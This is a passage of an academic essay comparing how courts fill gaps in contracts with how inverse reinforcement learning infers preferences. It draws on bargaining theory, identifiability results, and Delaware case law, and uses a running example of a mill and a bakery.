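Arbel and Hoffman propose letting each side offer a model's prediction as evidence, which the other side could then attack. They don't want models to replace judges. In a dispute like the one about the bottles, the manufacturer's lawyer might report that a model gives an 87% probability that the forecast is binding. The lawyer would have to disclose the model, its version, the exact prompt, the settings, and any access it had to the internet or other tools. The buyer's lawyer could then try another prompt or another model. The judge could order tests of how much the wording matters, or appoint a neutral expert. Courts would punish anyone who fabricated an output.

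Judges should be just as open about using a model. Arbel and Hoffman compare a judge who privately asks a model to fill a gap to one who commissions an expert report that nobody can cross-examine. They think the judge should tell the parties in advance that he or she plans to consult a model.

All six models gave the same answer for 89 of the 119 contracts, and that answer was right 87 times (98%). Because the models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent sources would be. Both unanimous errors concerned clauses that reversed a default, so agreement should reassure a judge less when there are signs that the deal was unusual.

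Parties could also name a model in the contract, in what Arbel and Hoffman call a choice-of-model clause. This would stop either side from shopping for a favourable model after a dispute begins. It would also let the parties ask the model about possible gaps before signing. If the model's answer was that the mill pays for detours, and both the mill and the bakery were content with that, they could safely leave the point out.

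Grimmelmann and colleagues had already criticised the idea of agreeing on a model in advance. They argue that if small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, the parties must agree on the wording too, and many of its details depend on the particular dispute. The mill and the bakery would have to agree on how to ask about closed roads, and they might as well agree on who pays when a road closes. This objection is strongest for risks that the parties can foresee. For unforeseen risks, they could only agree on a general procedure and hope it works.

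Arbel and Hoffman would use a model for one-off deals only if the parties had asked for it in the contract. Their example is a dispute between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether an engagement for Passover included a second Seder, the ritual meal. Orthodox and Reform Jews follow different practices, which a model working from the text might miss.

### Does predicting a clause mean inferring a preference?

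None of these tests required working out what anyone wanted. A model that has seen enough contracts may have learned that certain clauses tend to appear together, such as a high price and generous promises by the seller. It can then predict one from the other, as you can predict high tide from past tides without knowing that the moon causes it. This is closer to imitation than to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it needs no reward function.

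Preferences probably help to create these patterns. Arbel and Hoffman explain that the price depends on who bears which risks, and that who bears them depends on the rules for excusing or ending performance. The parties' preferences therefore affect many parts of the contract at once. But a model can use the resulting pattern without representing those preferences. We can't tell from the scores whether the models changed their predictions for the reversed contracts because they inferred that the parties had different priorities, or simply because they recognised a contract of the kind that favours sellers.

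A better test would use an event that no earlier contract had covered, so that the models had no clause to imitate. This is hard to do by hiding clauses, because someone has already written every hidden clause. The contracts filed after the models finished training were new, but most of their clauses were probably of familiar kinds. Hiding clauses about a risk that drafters began to mention only after training ended would come closer to this test.

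The models' success therefore only partly supports the strong thesis. It shows that a skilled reader can often recover what the parties agreed, which the thesis requires, but not that the reader does so by estimating preferences. A judge may fill a common gap in a standard contract well by copying what other drafters wrote.

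## Whose preferences does a bargain between two parties reveal?

A judge who tries to work out what the parties wanted, instead of copying terms from other contracts, finds that they wanted different things. In a flour contract, the bakery wanted cheap flour delivered to its door, and the mill wanted a high price and short trips. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers one person's reward function, whereas a contract is a compromise between two parties.

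Treating the mill and the bakery as if they had a single set of aims works for deciding who drives, but not who pays. The joint surplus, the total gain to both parties from a deal, is greatest (£60) if the mill takes the detour, whereas each pound the bakery pays is a gain to the mill and an equal loss to the bakery.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, to predict how two parties will split a gain. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without a deal. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) defines the solution as the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point.

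Suppose the ordinary price of the flour just covers the mill's ordinary costs, and the £100 is what the flour is worth to the bakery after paying that price. The parties then only have to agree on what the bakery pays, on top of that price, for delivery by the detour. If neither has a fallback, the bakery gains £100 minus the payment, and the mill gains the payment minus £40. Multiplying the two gains gives 40 × 20 = 800 for a payment of £60, and 20 × 40 = 800 for £80. The product is highest when the bakery pays £70, which gives 30 × 30 = 900, so that is the payment.

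Nash proved that maximizing the product of the two parties' gains is the only bargaining rule that satisfies four conditions. The rule wastes no possible gain, treats parties in identical positions alike, and gives the same result if an unchosen option is removed. The result also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure either party's gains, because doubling one party's numbers doubles every product and the same option still has the largest. This helps because inverse reinforcement learning often can't determine the scale of a reward function.

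If one party has more bargaining power, its gain gets a larger exponent in the product. When the parties are splitting money, this leads to a simple formula, which *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) uses for patent royalties:

a party's share = its fallback + its bargaining weight × (joint surplus − both fallbacks)

The two weights add up to one, so equal power means a weight of one half each.

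| | Left to split after fallbacks | Bakery pays | Mill gains | Bakery gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, no fallback | £60 | £70 | £30 | £30 |
| Mill has two-thirds of the weight, no fallback | £60 | £80 | £40 | £20 |
| Equal power, bakery can collect the flour | £30 | £55 | £15 | £45 |

In the last row, the bakery could get £100 − £70 = £30 without the mill's help, which leaves only £30 of the joint surplus to split.

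The mill makes the trip in all three cases, and both parties' preferences stay the same. A judge who knew only the parties' exact reward functions would know who should make the trip, but not whether the bakery should pay £55, £70 or £80.

Bargaining power depends partly on how many other mills there are and who makes the first offer, which are facts about the market and the procedure. A supporter of the strong thesis could still try to explain some of it by the parties' preferences. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) traces one way of doing so to Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two people take turns making offers and delay makes a deal worth less to them. The more patient party gets the larger share, and patience is a preference.

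The £55 figure assumes that the bakery collects its own flour for as long as the two sides disagree. If the bakery could use its van only by ending the talks for good, models like Rubinstein's usually imply that the van would affect the price only if using it gained the bakery more than the deal it would make without a van. The bakery already gains £30 by paying £70, and using the van would gain it no more than that, so the bakery would still pay £70.

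For the van to get the bakery better terms, the mill also has to know about it. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies parties who each know only their own fallback. It proves that if they are splitting money and always reach an efficient deal, a better fallback can't increase a party's expected gain. If it could, a bakery without a van would claim to have one.

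Bargaining power can even affect who drives. *The Effect of Bargaining Power on Contract Design* examines the view, common in law and economics for decades, that power should affect only the price. That view can fail when parties have private information. Suppose the mill can make the trip for £40 and can dictate terms, but thinks the bakery's van is equally likely to cost £70 or £45 a trip. If the mill charges just under £70, it gains nearly £30 half the time, or about £15 on average. If it charges just under £45, the bakery always accepts, but the mill gains less than £5. So the mill charges nearly £70, and a bakery whose van costs £45 makes the trip itself, even though the mill could have made it for less.

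The mill must also resist making a lower offer later. *How Bargaining Power Affects Non-Price Terms in Contracts* (Choi and Triantis, 2024) accordingly counts the power to commit not to renegotiate as one of three components of bargaining power, along with a lack of competition and the power to dictate terms.

*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (2025) used eBay offers to estimate that, for the median product, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A court that imagines the parties reaching the best joint deal therefore idealises them as bargainers.

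### Filling gaps according to bargaining power

Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, considers gaps that only affect how the parties divide the gain. The clearest example is a missing price, because no single price maximises the joint surplus. Ben-Shahar proposes that courts choose the term the parties would have reached given their relative bargaining power. This term would be in the middle of the range if the parties were equally strong, and would otherwise favour the stronger one.

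In the car industry, for example, many suppliers compete to sell to a few manufacturers. Their contracts often don't set the price of the spare parts that manufacturers later resell at a large premium. A court could split the profit evenly, but Ben-Shahar would give most of it to the manufacturer, which could have dictated the price. Nissan's contracts did so by requiring suppliers to sell spare parts for fifteen years at the price negotiated for the original production run.

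Ben-Shahar doesn't claim that this is fair. He argues that if courts favour the weaker party or split the difference, the stronger party will insist on an express term. The parties then pay to negotiate and draft it, and the weaker party ends up no better off.

The proposal conflicts with the American *Restatement*'s preference for community standards of fairness, but Ben-Shahar finds several decisions that come close to the proposal. In a 1983 case, a contract clause excused a seller from delivering to its buyer because the seller's own supplier had failed to deliver. The contract didn't specify whether the seller or the buyer could claim compensation from the supplier. The court let the seller keep the claim because it saw no reason to give the buyer the benefit of the seller's "superior negotiating position".

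To apply this approach to the flour contract, the judge would have to choose a weight for the mill. Some of the evidence is easy to observe, such as how many mills competed for the bakery's business. American courts already assess bargaining power when they decide whether a term is unconscionable or whether somebody signed under duress. But they usually do so to protect the weaker party, who is happy to prove that the other side was strong. Under Ben-Shahar's rule, the mill would have to prove its own strength, which could make the judge less sympathetic or invite questions about whether it has a monopoly.

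Ben-Shahar also recognises that overall strength may not be what matters. A strong mill may have left closed roads out of the contract because it knew the bakery would refuse a harsh term. Or it may have already used its strength to get a high price for the flour, in which case an £80 payment for the detour would reward it twice. The court would normally consider the parties' strength at signing, but if they had agreed to settle a price later, it would consider their strength then.

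A court can often tell which party was stronger, but it can rarely measure the difference. If the judge gives the mill 60% of the weight instead of two-thirds, the payment falls from £80 to £76, and the evidence is unlikely to be precise enough to show which weight is right. American patent law has faced a similar problem, because courts often set damages by imagining a negotiation over a royalty. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that an expert couldn't start from Nash's even split without showing that the assumptions behind it fitted the case.

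Occasionally a court has better evidence because the record includes an actual trade between money and the disputed obligation, so nobody has to estimate bargaining power in general. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962), a mining company had broken its promise to restore a family's farmland. The work would have cost $29,000, but leaving it undone had lowered the farm's value by only $300. The family had given up a customary payment of $3,000 to get the promise. Ben-Shahar argues that this shows roughly what sum the parties would have negotiated in place of restoration, and that the trial court's award of $5,000 was close to it once one adds other losses. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reduced the award to $300.

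### Looking for the surplus-maximising reading

Gerhart and Kostritsky (2015), in *Efficient Contextualism*, argue that courts should look for the reading that maximises the parties' joint surplus, given the undisputed terms, rather than try to simulate a bargain. They also argue that courts can't settle a dispute by finding the parties' common intention, because if the parties disagree about a term, either they never had a common intention or one of them is being dishonest about it.

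In Gerhart and Kostritsky's method, each side states the facts that would have to be true for its reading to maximise the surplus, and the court decides which set of facts is more probable. One of their examples is a dispute between a television station and an advertising agency that had bought airtime for a client. The client went bankrupt without paying, and the contract did not specify whether the station or the agency should bear the loss. Gerhart and Kostritsky would presume that the loss falls on whichever party could handle the risk more cheaply, unless that party had paid the other to take it. The agency dealt directly with the client and had required payment before the advertisements ran, so the loss should fall on the agency.

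By the same reasoning, the mill would pay for the detour, because it can deal with a closed bridge more cheaply than the bakery can. The judge would need facts about roads, fuel and vans, which are much easier to establish than bargaining power. The judge also wouldn't have to choose among £55, £70 and £80, because the contract already fixes the price of delivered flour.

The difficulty is the exception for a party that paid the other to take the risk. The mill may have accepted a lower price for the flour because the bakery agreed to bear the cost of detours. In Gerhart and Kostritsky's example, a company that wants to use a trademark on jukeboxes might pay a high fee for a licence that the owner can end only for good cause, or a low fee for one that the owner can end at any time. Either deal could maximise the surplus, so the court has to work out which one the parties made.

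Gerhart and Kostritsky acknowledge that the court's reading will also divide the surplus, and that clear evidence of an adjusted price is rare. In the flour case, with a one-in-ten chance of a closure, the adjustment might be as little as £4, which a judge could easily mistake for ordinary price variation.

Their method also can't supply a missing price. In the *KSY Juice Blends* case, English judges filled such a gap with a reasonable or market price. Ben-Shahar would often accept that answer, because a market with many buyers and sellers leaves neither party much room to get a better deal. The hardest cases are like the one about car parts, where there is no market price and the only evidence is the parties' relationship.

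### Inferring the aims of several people

A supporter of the strong thesis can reply that IRL can be applied to more than one person. In inverse game theory, researchers observe several people whose choices affect each other and try to infer what each of them wants. Multi-agent IRL does the same for people who make a series of decisions. Both usually assume that the behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their own choice while the others kept theirs. A judge could use such a method to infer separate reward functions for the mill and the bakery, and then predict their bargain.

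Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, estimated buyers' valuations (the most each would pay) in auctions where buyers and sellers can revise their offers at any time. They first trained a program to imitate traders, using about 6.1 million records of behaviour from more than 9,000 experimental sessions. They then trained an artificial bidder to do as well as possible in simulated markets, given its valuation and attitude to risk. Finally, they looked for the valuations and risk attitudes that would make this bidder behave like the real buyers. Their estimates were considerably more accurate than those of earlier methods.

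*Inferring Private Valuations from Behavioral Data in Bilateral Sequential Bargaining* (Cui and Yu, 2023) studies a setting closer to a contract, in which one buyer and one seller exchange offers. The method uses each person's offers to find a range in which that person's valuation must lie, then calculates a probability for each value in the range. For example, if the bakery offers £60 for the detour, the trip is presumably worth at least £60 to it. The method outperformed earlier ones on real bargaining data.

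These results show that several people's preferences can be inferred from their strategic behaviour, although the problem of multiple explanations is worse than with one person. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that any equilibrium is consistent with players who care about nothing, just as any behaviour in ordinary IRL is consistent with a reward of zero everywhere.

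*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses two hunters to illustrate a further difficulty. Each can hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which one can catch alone. An observer who sees both hunt the stag learns only that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other stayed with the stag. The observer learns nothing about how they value the other outcomes, so both columns below fit the observation.

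| What the hunters do | One possible set of rewards | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2 each | 2 each |
| One hunts the stag, the other the hare | 0 each | −1 for the stag hunter, 2 for the hare hunter |
| Both hunt the hare | −1 each | −10 each |

With the first set of rewards, each hunter should choose the stag whatever the other does. With the second, one hunting the stag and the other the hare is also an equilibrium. The two sets therefore support different predictions about what the hunters might do next. Similarly, the signed flour contract suggests that neither party preferred to walk away, but reveals little about what either would have accepted if the other had made a different offer.

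Researchers need further assumptions to narrow the possibilities. Freihaut and Ramponi assume that each player gets a bonus for varying their choices, which guarantees a single equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) lets players depart somewhat from equilibrium, but assumes that each player's reward is a weighted sum of features the researcher already knows. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates both what players want and how reliably they pursue it. It has to assume that the overall scale of the rewards is known, because otherwise a careless player with strong preferences would look exactly like a careful player with weak ones.

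Weaker assumptions usually lead to less precise answers. *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions* (2026) assumes only that people don't bid more than an item is worth to them, and that they stop bidding when they would profit more by waiting for a later auction. These assumptions yield upper and lower bounds on the distribution of valuations. A judge who learned only that the bakery should pay between £40 and £70 would still have to choose a figure.

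Barbara and colleagues estimate the full set of rewards that fit the behaviour instead of choosing a single explanation. They show that even this can be impossible from a finite record. An action that a player never takes could be worse than the alternatives, but one that the player sometimes takes must be exactly as good. Since no finite record can distinguish "never" from "almost never", they need to assume either that players take each action they use at least a certain fraction of the time, or that the players are only approximately in equilibrium. With the minimum-frequency assumption, halving the error takes roughly four times as many observations, and the mill and the bakery signed only one contract.

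### Can economists recover bargaining power?

To predict the payment for the detour, the judge would need to know the parties' bargaining weights as well as their preferences. Suppose the judge discovers that the bakery once paid £55 for a similar trip that cost the mill £40. Fallbacks, bargaining power or preferences could each explain that price. The two may have had equal power, with the bakery able to collect the flour itself for £70. Or the bakery may have had no fallback and the mill only a quarter of the bargaining weight, since 40 + ¼ × 60 = 55. Or they may have had equal power and the bakery no fallback, but the flour was worth only £70 to the bakery that day.

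Economists can separate these explanations better with a lot of data. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, used about 265,000 negotiations over used cars to estimate what buyers and sellers thought the cars were worth. Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, measured a party's power as its actual gain divided by what it could have gained by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Dealers buying cars had about as much power as sellers on average, but sellers had much more when they were manufacturers or when many buyers competed. *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation* shows how to estimate valuations in such markets without knowing the exact rules of the bargaining.

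Estimates of bargaining power can still reflect mistakes in the model. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to play entrepreneurs or investors, so neither role should have attracted better bargainers. With one investor, the best-fitting Nash weights were nevertheless 0.645 for the entrepreneur and 0.355 for the investor. With two investors, the model fitted best when it gave the investors all the power, but their estimated weight fell to 0.462 after the model was revised further. Since changing the model moved the estimate that far in a controlled experiment, a court should be wary of any weight that an expert calculates from a commercial contract.

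People also follow bargaining habits that the usual models don't explain. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* examined more than 25 million eBay listings and found that stronger parties and those with better alternatives did get better deals, but that people also tended to make and accept offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If the mill had asked for £80 and the bakery had offered £50, they would settle at £65 by following this habit. A judge with a record of the offers could predict that figure without estimating what either party wanted. However, firms negotiating a long supply contract may not haggle like people on eBay.

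## Is there always an answer for the court to find?

A judge unsure about the mill's bargaining power could learn something from a hundred earlier deals, but other doubts would remain however many deals the judge saw. Researchers call an answer identifiable if enough evidence would single it out, and they have worked out in some detail when the answers sought by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are not identifiable. Contract lawyers rarely use the word, but they have long argued about similar cases.

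### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes IRL as ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a unique answer, because even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Assuming noisy rationality usually rules out the zero reward, since a driver who cared about nothing would then choose roads at random.

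Behaviour that fits one reward function can also fit many others. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a noisily rational person's choices depend only on the differences in value between the available actions, so a change to the reward function that raises all those values equally doesn't affect behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that a set of reward functions fits the same behaviour whether people are assumed to always choose the best option or to follow either of two versions of noisy rationality.

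*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves exactly which changes to a reward function leave a noisily rational person's behaviour unchanged in a fixed environment. Some are changes to rewards in situations that never arise. For example, while the bridge is open, the driver's record is consistent with any reward for driving round a closed bridge.

The other changes are called potential shaping, and they add rewards that later ones cancel out. Suppose an observer adds 10 points for taking the turning to a village and subtracts 10 for leaving the village. The two cancel for every lorry that goes through the village, so the total for each route stays the same. Then a fallen tree blocks the village road, and lorries that take the turning have to turn back before reaching the village. Taking the turning now wastes fuel under the original reward function but earns 10 points each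 time under the altered one, so a program that used the altered one might send lorries up the blocked road all day.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by observing people in different environments or by making further assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of people who read fiction in instalments. The researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero to the reader, which let them work out the value of reading on. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A program that had only matched the expert's behaviour then failed completely, but one that had recovered a reward function learned to crawl. The guarantee behind the second program holds only if the reward depends on the robot's situation, not on its actions, and the outcome of every action is certain.

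A judge needs to know only enough about the reward functions of the mill and the bakery to decide who drives and who pays. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly seeks only a reward function under which a player would respond to the other player in roughly the same way as under the true one. Even this can be impossible if the observer has seen only one fixed pair of strategies, and a judge with a single signed contract has no more evidence than that.

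### Rational and anti-rational bakers

All of these results assume that people more or less pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming this. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Suppose a baker always buys from the cheapest mill. Here are three explanations:

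| What the baker wants | How the baker chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheap flour | Picks the best option |
| Expensive flour | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Buys the cheapest flour regardless |

The explanations make the same predictions in every market, so watching the baker for longer doesn't help. An observer who starts out 99% sure of the first will still be 99% sure after a thousand purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can explain any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

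Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle what the baker wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the baker who wants expensive flour and chooses badly is about as simple as the one who wants cheap flour and chooses well, because a couple of minus signs turn one program into the other. The baker who wants nothing is even simpler, or nearly as simple, because the program needs little more than a description of the purchases.

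A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify which mistakes people make and how large they are. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove it, and their results about simplicity hold only for programming languages they consider reasonable.

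Nobody thinks that bakers are anti-rational, and people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. Their result is no reason to give up on IRL, but it shows that part of every answer comes from the observer.

The observer in their argument already knows what the person would do in every situation. So even a judge who knew for certain what the mill and the bakery would have agreed about the bridge couldn't deduce from that alone what either wanted.

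### Three kinds of silence

Contracts raise a further problem, because sometimes the parties never had a common wish. Arbel and Hoffman describe three kinds of silence, of which the unwritten understanding is the easiest for a court. Suppose the mill and the bakery both assumed that the lorry would use the hill road, as it had during the last flood, and thought a clause about it would be a waste of money. The judge then has a fact to discover, with help from letters, earlier contracts and the history of the flood, and faces much the same uncertainty as in any other case about what happened.

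If neither party thought about the bridge, no record of what they intended can exist. The judge can only ask what they would have agreed to, and the answer depends partly on how the judge imagines that conversation.

Or they may have discussed the bridge and disagreed. Suppose the mill wanted £70 for each detour, the bakery refused to pay more than £40, and they signed anyway. A complete record of their talks would only make it clearer that they had no common intention. Better inference can't help in such a case, though Arbel and Hoffman guess that most live disputes are not of this kind.

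In *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, Ben-Shahar (2004) explains why sensible people sign such contracts. Negotiation manuals advise settling the easy points first, because progress on those gives both sides a reason to resolve the rest. The difficult point may also never matter. Ben-Shahar cites the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved, roughly, that rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's opinions can't go on disagreeing, because each will treat the other's opinion as evidence. If the mill and the bakery still disagree after long talks, they probably started from different beliefs about the bridge or couldn't credibly share what they knew.

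Such parties want to be bound by what they have settled, but each also wants a veto over the rest. The usual methods of gap-filling remove that veto, because if courts always supply a reasonable term, leaving a point open has the same effect as agreeing to that term.

Ben-Shahar therefore proposes a "pro-defendant" default for deliberate gaps. Whoever asks the court to enforce the contract must accept the reasonable term that most favours the other side. His example is a lease that leaves out the rent, where reasonable rents run from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. A tenant who sues to enforce it has to pay $5,000, and a landlord who sues can charge only $3,000. In the flour case, if reasonable charges for the detour run from £40 to £70, the bakery could insist on delivery by paying £70, or the mill could do so by accepting £40.

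Ben-Shahar argues that this respects what the defendant agreed to. The defendant kept a veto in the hope of getting good terms, so it has no reasonable ground for rejecting the best ones. Some courts have used the same idea. In a 1961 California case, a buyer agreed to pay $50,000 for 16 of a seller's 450 acres, but they didn't settle which 16. When the seller backed out, the court allowed the buyer to enforce the deal only for a plot the seller chose. Other courts have let buyers enforce contracts with no agreed payment terms by paying the full price at once in cash.

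The proposal uses information about preferences, because the court has to know what each side would have liked best. But the strong thesis says that the missing term is the one that scores best under the parties' reward functions when the bridge closes, whereas under Ben-Shahar's rule the same preferences and closure lead to a charge of £40 or £70, depending on who sues. The rule is also a rather weak form of enforcement. A tenant who can rent a similar flat for $4,000 has little reason to sue for the right to pay $5,000, unless she has already spent money on this one. Ben-Shahar wants to protect that kind of early spending, which he thinks makes successful deals more likely.

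Parties can leave a gap deliberately without disagreeing about how to fill it. Some are happy to leave a point to an arbitrator, and Ben-Shahar doesn't propose his rule for them. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue in *More Is Less* that even parties who agree on a reasonable split of the gains can do better by leaving an event out of the contract, because a clause about one event becomes a reference point when they later negotiate about others. If the contract set a charge of £55 for a closed bridge, for instance, the mill might demand £55 whenever it snowed. So a judge who learned that the parties had deliberately left out closed roads still wouldn't know whether they had disagreed.

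### Which hypothetical bargain?

If the parties overlooked the point, the judge has to imagine a bargain. Charny argues that the judge must first decide how general the question is and how far to idealise the parties. Evidence doesn't settle these choices, even if the judge knows everything about the flour trade. Suppose this baker wrongly believed the detour would cost the mill £90, so would have sent the bakery's own van for £70. Most other bakeries are close to their mills and could collect for £20, while a detour usually costs £40. But most contracts in the trade copy an old form that cancels the day's delivery if a road closes.

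| What the judge asks | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would this mill and this bakery have agreed, given what they believed? | The bakery collects |
| What would they have agreed if they were rational and fully informed? | The mill drives |
| What do mills and bakeries usually agree? | No delivery that day |
| What is the best rule for mills and bakeries in general? | The bakery collects |

The judge needs a reason to ask one of these questions rather than another. More facts about roads or bakers wouldn't help, because the judge already has them all.

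Charny illustrates the choice with two American judges. In a 1968 case about an indemnity clause, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, Justice Traynor of California looked at all the credible evidence to find what these particular parties had intended. Twenty years later Judge Kozinski attacked that approach in a case about early repayment of a loan. He thought courts should give standard terms a standard meaning, and Charny reads him as also asking what rational parties would have wanted.

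Traynor argued that words have no meaning apart from their context. Charny replies that this is true but doesn't determine how much context, or what kind, a judge should consider. The judge also has to interpret the context, such as letters and trade customs, and has no more direct access to its meaning than to the contract's.

In Charny's view, the choice depends on why the law enforces contracts. A judge might value contracts because they make people think their plans through and stand by them. That judge would be reluctant to rescue parties who forgot something, and might treat the contract's silence as leaving each side free to do as it liked. A judge who values contracts because they help people carry out joint projects would be readier to supply the missing term. Both judges care about the parties' freedom to choose, and they could disagree about the gap while agreeing on every fact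 about the mill and the bakery.

Within one legal system, the law often settles this choice for the judge. English courts ask about reasonable people in the parties' position, so an English judge usually has a well-defined question to answer. But precedent sets that question, and the mill and the bakery did not choose it.

### Choosing a model of rationality

A researcher who uses IRL also has to decide how to model people's mistakes, and that choice can change the result. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They ran two programs on the same record of her behaviour. The first assumed noisy rationality, and after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to her caring little about the task. The second allowed for the possibility that she gives extra weight to whatever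 is immediate, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned that conclusion a high probability.

Assumptions about what a person knew matter just as much. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, argues more generally that we can infer what people want from their choices only by making assumptions about their options, their information and the noise in their decisions.

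This is close to Charny's question about idealisation, since both require someone to decide which choices were mistakes. But a model of rationality is partly a claim about psychology, so evidence can count for or against it. Alice's finishing on the last day counts against the view that she plans perfectly, because a perfect planner would have done the task at once or not at all. Knowing the psychology doesn't settle the question of idealisation, because the judge still has to decide whether the baker's mistake should count.

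A program faces that decision when it acts. If it imitates the baker, it copies the mistake and sends the van. If it infers that the baker wants cheap delivery and then plans from the true costs, it corrects the mistake and lets the mill deliver. IRL normally works in the second way, so it idealises people by design. Judges resemble it most when they ask what informed and rational parties would have agreed. A judge who asks what these two would actually have signed, mistakes included, is mainly predicting behaviour, which can be done with or without reward functions.

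The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found therefore affects judges who want to correct the parties' errors more than those who only want to predict the bargain. To correct the errors, a judge has to separate them from the parties' wishes, which prediction doesn't require. That separation depends on assumptions that the evidence can't supply.

Generality has a looser counterpart in IRL. An engineer with little data about one driver may pool it with the records of many drivers, and can test how well the result predicts that driver's routes. A judge's choice of a general rule also affects people who haven't signed a contract yet, so the rule's accuracy for one mill and one bakery isn't all that matters.

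### Asking, waiting and refusing

When the evidence doesn't settle the answer, a learning program can report that several answers remain possible, as Bayesian IRL does, or it can ask a person. For example, a program with data only on open bridges could usefully ask about closed ones. But the person's answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people described their own values.

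A court has to decide between the litigants, but it can do so without filling the gap. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an employer had agreed to pay an employee "a fair share" of the profits. As Ben-Shahar recounts, the New York court held that this was too indefinite to enforce because the agreement didn't specify a fraction, so the employer kept the money. Judges traditionally justify such refusals by reasoning that the parties should make their own contracts.

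Whether a court fills a gap can depend more on why a term is missing than on which term it is. If an American contract for the sale of goods omits payment terms, the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules for commercial deals, makes the full price due when the buyer receives the goods. But if the contract says that payment terms are "to be agreed" and the parties never agree, a court may refuse to enforce it. A court that refuses could have supplied the same term, but it holds back because the parties reserved the decision for themselves. Many courts now take a middle course, requiring such parties to negotiate honestly and sometimes awarding compensation to one that relied on the deal.

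Delaware judges treat the decision to fill a gap as a separate step. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Clarifies Nuances of Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2026) sets out the three questions Vice Chancellor Laster (2026) asked in *Facilities Holdings, LLC v. ASM Global Parent, LLC*, a case about contracts to sell food and drink at sports and entertainment venues. He asked whether there was a gap, whether the court should fill it, and, if so, what the parties would have agreed. On the second question he remarked, "Not all gaps should be filled." The same sentence appears in an earlier Delaware opinion, summarised in Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Nuances of Implied Covenant of Good Faith* (2014). The judge determines the parties' preferences only at the third question, although evidence about them can also bear on the second.

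*Delaware Chancery Clarifies Implied Covenant Limits* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) lists the gaps in a contract that Laster would not fill. The parties may have considered a term and rejected it, been content with the ordinary law, or left the point open for strategic reasons, such as keeping an argument for later litigation. He would fill a gap where the missing term was so basic that nobody would have thought to write it down.

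Oversights are harder to classify, because the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in the Johnson & Johnson case excludes them from gap-filling. Laster observed that people with enough money and imagination could anticipate almost anything. He suggested asking whether the parties could realistically have dealt with the event. That test would leave judges more gaps to fill, but he sits in a lower court, and the Supreme Court may not accept his reading.

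The vendor had a right to extend its contracts, but if the company running the venues changed owners, extensions at two of them also needed the landlords' consent. A competitor of the vendor bought the company, and the landlords then refused. The vendor alleged that the company had secretly urged them to refuse. The company replied that the gap was deliberate. It argued that the contract required commercially reasonable efforts to get consent everywhere else but required nothing here, so the vendor had accepted the risk of a refusal.

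Laster thought this would have been a good answer if the vendor had claimed that the company had to help. But the vendor claimed only that the company must not sabotage the extension. Laster applied the English "officious bystander" test and concluded that both sides would have said "of course" to a ban on sabotage. He let the claim go ahead, without yet deciding whether the allegations were true.

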